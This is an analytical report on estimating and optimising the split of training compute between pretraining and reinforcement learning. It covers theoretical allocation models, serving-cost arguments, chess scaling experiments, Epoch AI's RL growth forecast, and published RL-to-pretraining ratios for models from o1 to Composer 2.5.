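An outsider could correct for the base model given its pretraining loss and a curve showing how RL improves models at that loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses, but neither has published such a curve with RL compute in FLOP or GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues' chess curves can't substitute for one, because their slopes depend on the puzzles, the model sizes and the training method. For o1 and o3, the 15.5 points per tenfold step therefore describe only OpenAI's own runs on one mathematics test.

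## What theory says developers should spend

An outsider can estimate how much RL a closed developer used, which scores don't show, by working out how much it should have used. If developers divide their compute sensibly, their actual split should be close to the one that produces the best model for their budget. This method requires assumptions about how much each stage of training improves the model, but no disclosures from the developer.

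### The simplest model

Suppose capability rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of pretraining compute P, and by another fixed amount with every doubling of RL compute R. The developer has a total budget C:

capability = a log P + b log R, with P + R = C

With natural logarithms, an extra unit of compute adds a/P to capability in pretraining and b/R in RL. If one is larger, the developer should move compute to that stage, so at the best division they are equal:

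a/P = b/R, so R/P = b/a

The budget no longer appears in the result, so RL should get the same share of compute at any budget. If RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, as Ord's slopes imply, then b/a is 1/3 and RL should get a quarter of the compute.

The ratio applies to whichever resource limits the developer. A company that is short of chips should use a third as many GPU-hours for RL as for pretraining. If its chips do a quarter as much arithmetic per hour in RL as in pretraining, it will use only about 8% as many FLOP for RL.

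A developer that misses the best ratio needs surprisingly little extra compute to match the best division. The table shows how much, if b/a is 1/3.

| RL's share of compute | RL-to-pretraining ratio | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 25% | 33% | None |
| 50% | 100% | 14% |

When training compute grows fourfold a year, a 25% increase takes about two months. A competent company could therefore have a ratio anywhere from 5% to 100% without falling far behind, and an estimate that assumes the best ratio could be several times too high or too low.

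### When the best ratio changes with the budget

Power laws usually describe pretraining better than logarithms do. Suppose the finished model's error has two parts, one that pretraining reduces and one that RL reduces:

error = aP^(−α) + bR^(−β)

Here a and b are new constants, and α and β set how fast each part shrinks. Replacing R with C − P and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest error:

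αaP^(−α−1) = βbR^(−β−1)

Rearranging gives the best ratio:

R/P = k × P^((α − β) ÷ (1 + β)), where k = (βb ÷ αa)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

If α and β are equal, the ratio is again the same at every budget. If α is larger, the ratio rises with the budget. RL gets a growing share because its part of the error shrinks more slowly than pretraining's. Pretraining's part soon becomes small, and most of the remaining error is the part that only RL can reduce.

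As an invented example, let α be 0.5, β be 0.25, a be 1 and b be 0.05, with compute in units of 1e24 FLOP. Then k is 0.025^0.8, or 0.052, and the ratio grows as P^0.2.

| Pretraining FLOP | Best RL FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 5.2e22 | 5.2% |
| 1e26 | 1.3e25 | 13% |
| 1e28 | 3.3e27 | 33% |

With the two exponents swapped and the same starting ratio, the best ratio would fall to 2.4% at 1e26 FLOP.

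Even though one exponent is twice the other, the optimal ratio rises only about sixfold when pretraining compute grows 10,000-fold. OpenAI's RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. A larger budget can't have raised the optimal ratio that fast. More likely, OpenAI had started far below the optimal ratio, or its RL methods were improving quickly.

### Pope's argument from serving costs

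In an April 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope added a third cost, that of running the model for customers. Pope heads the chip start-up MatX, in which the podcast's host is an investor, and previously worked on Google's AI chips. A smaller model is cheaper to run, both when serving customers and when generating rollouts. A developer may therefore save money by choosing a smaller model and training it on more text than would be best for pretraining alone. Researchers call this overtraining.

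Pope began with a rule of thumb. When one cost falls as another rises, their total is often lowest where the two are about equal. For x + 1/x, for example, the minimum is at x = 1, where both terms are 1. Pope conjectured that the same holds roughly for training and serving, and set the costs of pretraining, RL and serving equal. For a model with N active parameters, they are:

Pretraining: 6 × N × pretraining tokens

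RL: (2 to 6) × N × RL tokens ÷ 0.3

Serving: 2 × N × served tokens ÷ 0.3

The RL multiplier is near 2 if the developer trains on few of its rollouts and 6 if it trains on all of them. The factor of 0.3 accounts for chips being less efficient when they generate text. N cancels, so if the costs are equal, the model generates 0.3 to 0.9 tokens in RL and serves 0.9 tokens for every token of pretraining. Pope rounded this to roughly equal numbers of tokens for pretraining, RL and serving.

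Pope's RL formula leaves out the trainer's forward pass and applies the low efficiency of generation to training as well. If we use the 8N rule and apply the 0.3 efficiency factor only to generation, RL takes as many GPU-hours as pretraining when it uses 47% as many tokens. It then uses 63% as many FLOP as pretraining.

Pope estimated the number of tokens from traffic. If a developer serves 500 million tokens a second and one model handles a tenth of that for two months, the model serves about 260 trillion tokens, which Pope rounded to 200 trillion. By the equal-cost argument, its pretraining should also use about 200 trillion tokens.

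The Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, is that a pretraining budget is best spent by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that is 2 trillion tokens. Pope concluded that frontier models may be trained on 100 times that many.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the developer serves | 500 million a second | Guess |
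| Part served by one model | A tenth | Guess |
| Time in service | Two months | Guess |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Guess |
| Efficiency of generation relative to training | 30% | Guess |
| Split between the three costs | Equal | Rule of thumb |
| Tokens per parameter, for pretraining alone | 20 | Published study |

None of these inputs comes from public prices or published usage figures. Pope used API prices only later in the lecture, to work out the memory cost of long contexts. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast said he had heard, without naming a source, that a frontier model was trained on 150 trillion tokens, which is close to Pope's figure.

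If the traffic per model, the time in service and the number of parameters could each be wrong by a factor of 3, the combined uncertainty is about a factor of 7, and the hundredfold figure could be anywhere from 15-fold to 700-fold. Two open models are near the low end of that range. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 20 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends for its active parameters, and Kimi K2 on 24 times as many.

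Pope's figures also don't fit most Claude models of 2026. Pretraining 100 billion active parameters on 200 trillion tokens takes 1.2e26 FLOP, and an equal amount of compute for RL would bring the total to about 2e26. Anthropic says most of its models that year used less than 1e26 FLOP in total.

The hundredfold overtraining figure comes from setting pretraining equal to serving. RL plays no part in it, although the podcast's title for this part of the lecture attributes the overtraining to RL. The host suggested that pretraining and RL together might equal serving instead, and Pope accepted this as equally valid. Adding RL in this way would halve the number of pretraining tokens.

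There is better evidence that overtraining makes sense once developers count the compute used for serving. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers models that make several attempts at each task. When it included the compute for those attempts, the best pretraining choice on eight tasks had far more tokens per parameter than standard scaling studies cover. This was still true after post-training.

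The equal-cost rule is exact only in a special case. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that the best split depends on how well one kind of compute replaces the other. If using ten times as much training compute cuts serving compute by 90%, the two should be equal. If it cuts serving compute by 99%, training should get two thirds of the total. The same algebra applies to the logarithmic model of pretraining and RL, where Ord's slopes give a three-to-one split.

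The shares differ by more than a factor of ten only if the exponents do, so it is much safer to conclude that the costs are of similar size than that they are equal. But Epoch AI warns that developers may run out of ways to trade one kind of compute for the other, and that they can't predict demand perfectly. Pope noted that a model may prove uncompetitive and serve few tokens, so a cautious developer would plan for less serving.

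### Measuring the best division in chess

The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues are the most direct test of how to divide compute, because the models are small enough for the researchers to try many divisions. The models read and write chess moves using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Before RL, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. During RL, they rewarded a model only if it got every move in a puzzle right.

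For four of their ten model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, they started RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This made 36 combinations, to which they fitted one formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ R − 20)

The score is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, and R is RL compute in FLOP. f is the score after 1e20 FLOP of RL, and it rises as the pretraining loss L falls. g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in R. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N.

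Predicting a single run from the other 35 gave a typical error of about 2 percentage points. Predicting all the runs of the largest size from the smaller ones gave an error of nearly 5 points.

The best share for RL rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% of total compute for the 20-million-parameter model. When they also used the formula to choose the model size, RL's share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. Those two shares correspond to RL-to-pretraining ratios of roughly 25% and 39%. As in the logarithmic model, many other ways of dividing the compute scored almost as well as the best one.

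The best ratio of RL to pretraining also depends on what the developer wants to improve. When Shen and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, RL barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. So two developers with the same budget and equally good methods could sensibly choose different ratios.

Extending the trend to frontier models is unsafe because the fitted results stop at 1e21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 1e26 run. The formula also tends to favour RL at larger budgets, because in it the benefit of a lower pretraining loss levels off while the benefit of RL has no ceiling. Shen and colleagues warn that the straight line holds only over the range they measured. They trained only one model size long enough to see a ceiling, which was between 12% and 47% of puzzles, depending on pretraining. If frontier models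 have similar ceilings, more RL will eventually help little without a better base model, and the best share for RL could fall.

Pretraining loss also falls faster with more data in chess than in language. In Shen and colleagues' fit, the reducible part of the loss fell with the 0.68 power of the number of tokens, compared with about 0.28 for language. In the two-part error model, RL's best share rises because pretraining's part of the error falls faster than RL's, so the rise may be weaker in language models, or absent. Shen and colleagues say that their exponents are not predictions for language models.

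*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the best share of the budget for RL first rises and then falls as the budget grows. The model uses single-layer networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. In it, pretraining finds useful features in the data. Supervised fine-tuning then corrects each decision in a sequence, although some of the corrections are wrong, and RL gives a reward only if the whole sequence is right.

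An untrained network that gets each of six decisions right half the time earns a reward in only one attempt in 64, so RL starts very slowly. Fine-tuning gets the network past this stage, and more fine-tuning also raises the level that RL eventually reaches. That may be why Patel and colleagues find that larger budgets can favour fine-tuning over RL. The percentages mean little for real language models, since the compute counted for pretraining depends on an assumed number of training steps. But their model does show that RL's share need not grow with the budget.

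### Why actual spending can be far from the best

The method would have been far off in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until then had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In the logarithmic model, that makes b at least as large as a, so the best ratio of post-training to pretraining compute was at least 1, while the actual ratio was about 0.01. If a and b were equal, a developer at that ratio would have needed five times as much compute for the same performance as one that divided its budget evenly.

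Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't close this gap quickly. More post-training would have required experiments, which take longer on larger models, and high-quality training data that OpenAI didn't yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model in the time available. If this outside interpretation is right, GPT-5's ratio reflected time pressure as much as what was optimal.

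Developers may also have been waiting for better methods. In a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, the host asked Anthropic's Sholto Douglas why the company wasn't spending more on RL. Douglas compared it to a space mission, where a ship that launches later can be faster because the technology has improved. Similarly, a developer wants to be sure of its algorithm before it pays for a large run. He added that RL can proceed in steps, whereas a mistake halfway through pretraining can ruin the run. The formulas above treat methods as fixed, so they leave out the value of waiting.

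A shortage of tasks can also hold RL back. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the article behind Mechanize's cost estimate, put the length of a rollout on a frontier task at about 100,000 tokens at the time. With 64 attempts per task and a model with 100 billion active parameters, that comes to:

64 × 100,000 × 8 × 100 billion = 5.1e18 FLOP per task

If the developer pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2e25 FLOP, it would need 2.3 million such tasks for one pass of RL to use as much compute as pretraining. With one million tasks, about as many as Reflection kept for Beam, RL would use 43% as much compute as pretraining, and with 100,000 it would use 4%. The developer could also reuse tasks, with diminishing returns.

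The cost of tasks also lowers the best ratio of RL to pretraining compute. If a developer spends as much on tasks as on RL compute, as Erdil and colleagues recommend, only half of its RL budget goes to compute. The best compute ratio is then half the spending ratio given by the formula.

An old base model changes the calculation more than any of these. The formulas assume that the developer pays for pretraining and RL together, but OpenAI kept bases of nearly the same quality for long periods, and a base that already exists costs nothing to use again. Suppose b/a is 1/3, the developer has an old base that took P₀ FLOP to pretrain, and it has a new budget of C FLOP. It can spend all of C on RL for the old base, or three quarters on a new base and a quarter on RL. With no improvement in pretraining methods, keeping the old base is better as long as:

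C < 2.1 × P₀

When the developer crosses that limit, it should train a new base, and its RL-to-pretraining ratio drops from 2.1 to 0.33. If RL is as productive as pretraining (b = a), the limit is 4 times P₀, and the ratio drops from 4 to 1. Better pretraining methods would make a new base worthwhile sooner, and a shortage of time would delay it. To estimate the ratio, an outsider who knew b/a exactly would therefore still need to know when the developer last trained a new base.

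## Comparing the estimates across model generations

The ratio for a particular model can't be derived from theory, so a history of RL's growth has to rely on estimates. The table lists them by date. "Disclosed" means the developer published the ratio or both of the amounts needed to calculate it. "Reconstructed" means outsiders calculated the ratio from the developer's figures. "Inferred" means at least one important input is a guess or comes from another model.

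| Model | Date | RL-to-pretraining ratio | Unit | Basis | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 0.4% | GPU-hours | Inferred | Factor of 6 or more |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 0.3% | FLOP | Reconstructed | Factor of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.3% | GPU-hours | Disclosed | Small, but excludes early experiments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Under 5%, all post-training | Not stated | Inferred | Unknown |
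| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 3.6% | GPU-hours | Inferred | Factor of 6 or more |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 8% to 15% | GPU-hours | Reconstructed | Factor of 2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | Not stated, probably GPU-hours | Disclosed in a chart | 2 to 8 times too high if read as FLOP |
| Composer 1 | October 2025 | About 5% | Not stated | Inferred | Factor of 2, plus the unknown unit |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | November 2025 | 9.1% | GPU-hours | Disclosed | Small |
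| Olmo 3 Think 32B | November 2025 | 0.4% | FLOP | Reconstructed | Factor of 2 to 3, probably too low |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10%, all post-training | Cost | Disclosed | No upper limit given |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100%, all post-training | Not stated | Disclosed | No upper limit given |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 170% to 300% | Not stated | Reconstructed | Up to 12 times too high if read as FLOP |
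| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 340% to 570% | Not stated | Reconstructed | Up to 12 times too high if read as FLOP |

The figure for o1 assumes that it took as many GPU-hours of RL as R1-Zero and that its base model, like o3's, took 28 million GPU-hours to pretrain.

Among open developers that pretrained their own base models, the ratio in GPU-hours or cost rose from about 5% to somewhere above 10% during 2025. The hundredfold increase from R1's 5.3% to Composer 2.5's 570% 16 months later is not a like-for-like comparison, because the models come from different developers and only DeepSeek had to pretrain its own base. All the ratios for 2026 are for Cursor's models. Public figures for that year's GPT, Claude and Gemini models give at most a limit on total compute.

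### The forecast that RL would catch up

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how long RL compute could keep growing tenfold every three to five months, roughly the pace from o1 to o3. At that pace, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs by about 2026, and could then grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected this slowdown within about a year if RL compute was already more than a thousandth of that used in the largest runs. It also warned that RL might stall earlier for lack of suitable problems.

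The date depends on three quantities. Let F be the compute of the largest runs, R the RL compute at the start, and m the number of months RL takes to grow tenfold:

months until RL catches up = log₁₀(F ÷ R) ÷ (1/m − log₁₀(4)/12)

Epoch AI put the largest runs at just over 1e26 FLOP, which is 2.22 orders of magnitude above the early estimate of 6e23 FLOP for R1's RL. If RL started at R1's level and grew tenfold every four months, it would grow by 0.25 orders of magnitude a month, while the largest runs would grow by about 0.05. The gap would shrink by 0.20 orders of magnitude a month, so RL would catch up in about 11 months.

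The table repeats the calculation from other starting points, with F at 1e26 and the middle of May 2025 as the start.

| RL compute at the start | Where the figure comes from | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6e24 FLOP | o3, as ten times the early R1 estimate | September 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| 6e23 FLOP | R1, early estimate | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
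| 1e23 FLOP | o3, as ten times R1-Zero by its training steps | April 2026 | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| 1e22 FLOP | R1-Zero, by its training steps | July 2026 | January 2027 | August 2027 |

Epoch AI's forecast corresponds to the row for 6e23 FLOP, since it assumed that frontier RL compute was near R1's. Correcting the early estimate for R1 delays the date by only about nine months at the middle growth rate.

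The other inputs change the dates even less. If the largest runs were already at 3e26 FLOP, RL would catch up two to three months later. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, with spending growing 2.6-fold and chips delivering 1.35 times as many FLOP per dollar. Using 3.5-fold growth instead of 4-fold moves every date by less than a month.

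If RL took a year to grow tenfold, on the other hand, the row for 6e23 FLOP would give December 2030.

### How the forecast turned out

Five pairs of models give some idea of how fast RL compute actually grew.

| Pair | Increase in RL compute | Months between releases | Months per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 10 times | 4 | 4 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 10 times | Just under 5 | 5 |
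| Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 | 20 times | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 | 1.9 times, including other training | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2 | At least 1.8 times | 10 | At most 40 |

The first three pairs fit the assumed pace, and two of them came after the forecast. In all three, RL started as a small part of training, at less than 1% of pretraining for o1, about 5% for Composer 1, and about 10% for Grok 3 if xAI's statements are accurate. Growth was slower from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, when Cursor was already using more compute than had gone into the base model. DeepSeek's growth also looks slow, but DeepSeek gave only a minimum for V3.2 and has fewer chips with which to scale up RL.

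RL compute can't have kept growing tenfold every four months until the end of 2026. At that pace, it would have risen from even the lowest estimate for o3, 1e23 FLOP, to 1e28 by December 2026. That is nearly twice what all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year at 10% utilisation. The company has bought many more since, but one model's RL would still have needed most of its chips. Epoch AI predicted that the growth would slow, though nobody outside OpenAI knows when it did.

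It is harder to tell whether RL reached the size of the largest runs. Grok 4 is the best candidate from 2025. If the bars in xAI's chart are in GPU-hours and pretraining took about 3e26 FLOP, RL took between 4e25 and 1.5e26 FLOP. That is close enough to the largest runs of the time to count the forecast as met at one company, well ahead of schedule.

Cursor's ratios above 1 support the forecast less than they seem to, because the forecast was about absolute size. Cursor used about 3.4e25 FLOP for Composer 2.5, including continued pretraining. If the largest runs grew fourfold from 1e26 FLOP in the year after the forecast, they would have reached 4e26 FLOP by May 2026, about twelve times what Cursor used.

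On the fourfold trend, the largest runs would use about 9e26 FLOP by December 2026, but Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP in total. RL in those models can't have reached the size of the largest runs, even if it took more compute than pretraining. The forecast assumed that the best models were roughly the ones trained with the most compute, which was reasonable in early 2025 but fits Anthropic's 2026 models poorly.

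Epoch AI also suggested that reasoning models might improve more slowly once RL had caught up. Its April 2026 review of progress showed no sign of this. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of ability, then tested them on later models. On three measures, separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models worked best, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the speedup may be smaller in other areas.

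That result doesn't refute the suggestion. While RL is catching up with pretraining, total progress speeds up temporarily, which looks like a lasting increase until it ends. The review was also too early to cover most of 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Better base models could hide a slowdown in what RL adds.

Epoch AI's later articles change some of the premises. In its 2025 article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to scale post-training productively. This suggests that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI had the compute to expand RL but didn't yet know how to use it well. At the start of 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining, so it could now expand both pretraining and RL. If it did, RL compute had to grow faster than pretraining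 compute to catch up.

In February 2026, Epoch AI wrote that much of the work since o3 had gone into applying RL to new kinds of task rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. It also noted that Anthropic had made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Shorter rollouts use less compute, so a developer can run many more of them without a matching rise in the total. Both points suggest that RL compute would grow more slowly than tenfold every few months, even at a company with spare chips.

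On balance, the forecast was right that RL would grow very quickly and then have to slow down, and its timing was good for the few developers that have published figures. The forecast remains untested for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### One history, two ratios

Part of any trend in the ratio comes from the counting rules, such as how to count RL when a developer trains several models on the same base. Kourabi and Patel believe that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o's base. If each model also continued from the previous one's weights, its RL total could include only the newest round or every round since the base.

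Suppose a developer pretrains a base with 1e26 FLOP and releases four models on it, each trained further from the one before.

| Release | New RL | Ratio, counting the newest round | Ratio, counting all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0e25 FLOP | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 2.3e25 FLOP | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Third | 2.7e25 FLOP | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 3.0e25 FLOP | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The fourth model's ratio is 0.3 if only the newest round is counted and 1 if all rounds are counted. Over the four releases, the ratio rises by half under the first rule and fivefold under the second. An outsider might conclude from the fivefold rise that the developer was rapidly shifting its compute to RL.

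The cumulative figure describes the weights better because they have been through all four rounds. The figure for the newest round is more useful for forecasting a developer's next run.

Whether to count earlier rounds of RL hardly mattered while RL was growing tenfold. If each round is ten times as large as the last, all the earlier rounds together add only 11% to the newest one, but if each is twice as large, they add as much as 100%. The choice therefore matters more as growth slows, which makes ratios from 2026 harder to compare than those from 2025.

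Cursor's compute figures for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 may overlap. Cursor's own training used about 3 times as much compute as the base model's training for Composer 2, and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5. Cursor says both models are built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, but this doesn't settle whether Composer 2.5 also inherited some of Composer 2's training. If Composer 2.5 started afresh, Cursor nearly doubled its training compute in two months. If it continued from Composer 2 and the 5.7 includes that model's training, the new training used about 2.7 times the base model's compute, slightly less than Cursor had used for Composer 2.

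A reported multiple may or may not include the base model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger described the training of Composer 2 as a "4× scale-up". The website Synopticon Research converted this into dollars, starting from about $8.8 million for the base model, Kimi K2.5. If the fourfold total includes the base, Cursor added $26 million, or 3 times the base compute. If it comes on top of the base, Cursor added $35 million, or 4 times the base compute. Cursor separately said that about a quarter of the compute came from the base, which supports the ratio of 3.

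### RL that moves between models

A developer can use successful rollouts from one model as text for pretraining the next. The new model then picks up some of what the old one learned by RL, but in a stage that everyone counts as pretraining.

Suppose the developer in the example pretrains a new base model with 2e26 FLOP, and a tenth of the tokens are rollouts from its older models. It then uses 4e25 FLOP for RL, or 20% of the pretraining compute. If we count the training on old rollouts as RL, 2e25 FLOP moves from pretraining to RL, and the figure becomes 6e25 ÷ 1.8e26, or 33%. Neither figure includes the compute used to generate the rollouts. That compute counts as part of the older models' RL if they produced the rollouts during training, and as data generation if the developer ran those models afterwards to produce pretraining data.

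Distillation from a larger model can change the result far more. Suppose the developer trains a small model with 1e25 FLOP of pretraining and 1e24 FLOP of RL, and also trains it to imitate the fourth model in the example. That larger model used 1e26 FLOP for pretraining and another 1e26 for RL.

- The small model's own ratio is 10%.
- Adding the teacher's RL to the numerator gives 1,010%.
- Adding the teacher's pretraining to the denominator as well gives 92%.

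The 1,010% figure is a bad measure because it counts only half of what went into the teacher. The other two are defensible for different purposes: the 10% reflects what it took to train the small model once the teacher existed, and the 92% reflects how much RL the whole line of models needed. A developer that releases one large model and several small ones distilled from it could truthfully report a low ratio for most of its products.

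Counting all development compute instead of only the final run can reverse a trend. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Stages that no longer separate

All of these rules depend on being able to tell RL from other training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki concedes that algorithmic progress can blur the distinction between training phases.

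Composer 2.5 is an example of the blurring. A rollout can contain hundreds of tool calls, so a single bad one hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore added a second source of feedback. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for instance, the training system inserts a short hint there listing the available tools. The hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. For that turn only, the trainer then moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards those it gives with the hint.

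This is distillation, with the hinted copy of the model as the teacher, but it happens during the RL run and on the same rollouts, so a breakdown of compute by stage would presumably count all of it as RL. It probably adds little compute, since the hinted copy has to run only for the turns being corrected. But if developers used this kind of feedback for most of their training, "RL compute" would no longer mean mainly training on rewards from a checker.

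Second-hand reports can also label compute misleadingly. Cursor's 85% share of Composer 2.5's compute includes continued pretraining, but the newsletter handyai (2026) calls it Cursor's "post-training and RL stack" in *Model Drop*. A reader who saw only that description would conclude that the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute was 5.7, but it could be as low as 3.4.

Hardware changes can also alter a ratio even if a developer divides its chips the same way. In a November 2026 entry in its *Publications*, Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Generating rollouts is much the same work as running agents for customers. If a developer's own chips followed these trends and it kept the same share of them on rollouts, it could generate 4.6 times as many tokens, and the GPU-hour ratio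 would stay the same. The FLOP ratio would rise, because generation would now use more of each chip's peak speed. The large gap between GPU-hours and FLOP in the open models of 2025 has therefore probably narrowed, and it would be a mistake to apply R1-Zero's factor of 12 to a run from late 2026.

### Who publishes a ratio

Most of the firm figures in the table come from developers that release their weights, such as DeepSeek and the Allen Institute. They tend to have fewer chips than the largest American companies and can often learn from stronger models' outputs, which reduces the RL they need. Their ratios are probably lower than those of a company that has to discover new abilities for itself.

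The highest ratios come from Cursor, which could use a base model that someone else had paid for. Cursor had a commercial reason to emphasize RL, its own contribution. When it released the first Composer in 2025, it didn't say where the base model came from. Willison reports that when Cursor researcher Sasha Rush was asked whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model, he replied, "Our primary focus is on RL post-training." Sanger later called leaving Kimi out of the Composer 2 announcement "a miss", according to The Indian Express.

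Cursor states that Composer 1.5's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute was above 1, but we can't infer much about the amount of post-training because the base model is unnamed. If the base took 3e24 FLOP to pretrain, as Kimi K2 did, post-training would have needed just over 3e24 FLOP. If it was a smaller model that took 5e23 FLOP, one-sixth as much post-training would have been enough.

Companies also choose when to disclose how much RL they use. A developer can announce it as a milestone when its RL compute passes its pretraining compute, but a rise in the ratio from 20% to 30% wouldn't interest customers or investors. High ratios are therefore more likely to become public among companies that don't publish full technical reports. xAI, for example, presented its Grok 4 chart at a product launch, where the size of the RL run was part of the sales pitch.

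Independent databases can't remove this bias if they rely on the same announcements. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 emitted 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide, assuming power from natural gas at 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour. That is about 314 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 240 million GPU-hours if each H100 uses 1.3 kilowatts including cooling. Split evenly, pretraining and RL would each take 25 days on xAI's 200,000 GPUs, which makes equal GPU-hours look quite achievable. But Epoch AI warns that its GPU-hour figures are based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the calculation adds no independent evidence that xAI did split GPU-hours equally.

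The bias also changes over time, which distorts the trend most. The entries for early 2025 are mainly from open developers and the later ones mainly from Cursor, so the table would show a steep rise even if no developer had changed its own ratio. Without xAI and Cursor, the highest ratio is either MiniMax-M1's 15% or DeepSeek-V3.2's, which is known only to be above 10%, and the entries end in December 2025. Comparisons within one company avoid this problem. Cursor's twentyfold increase from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, on an unchanged base, is better evidence of growth than any comparison between Cursor and DeepSeek.
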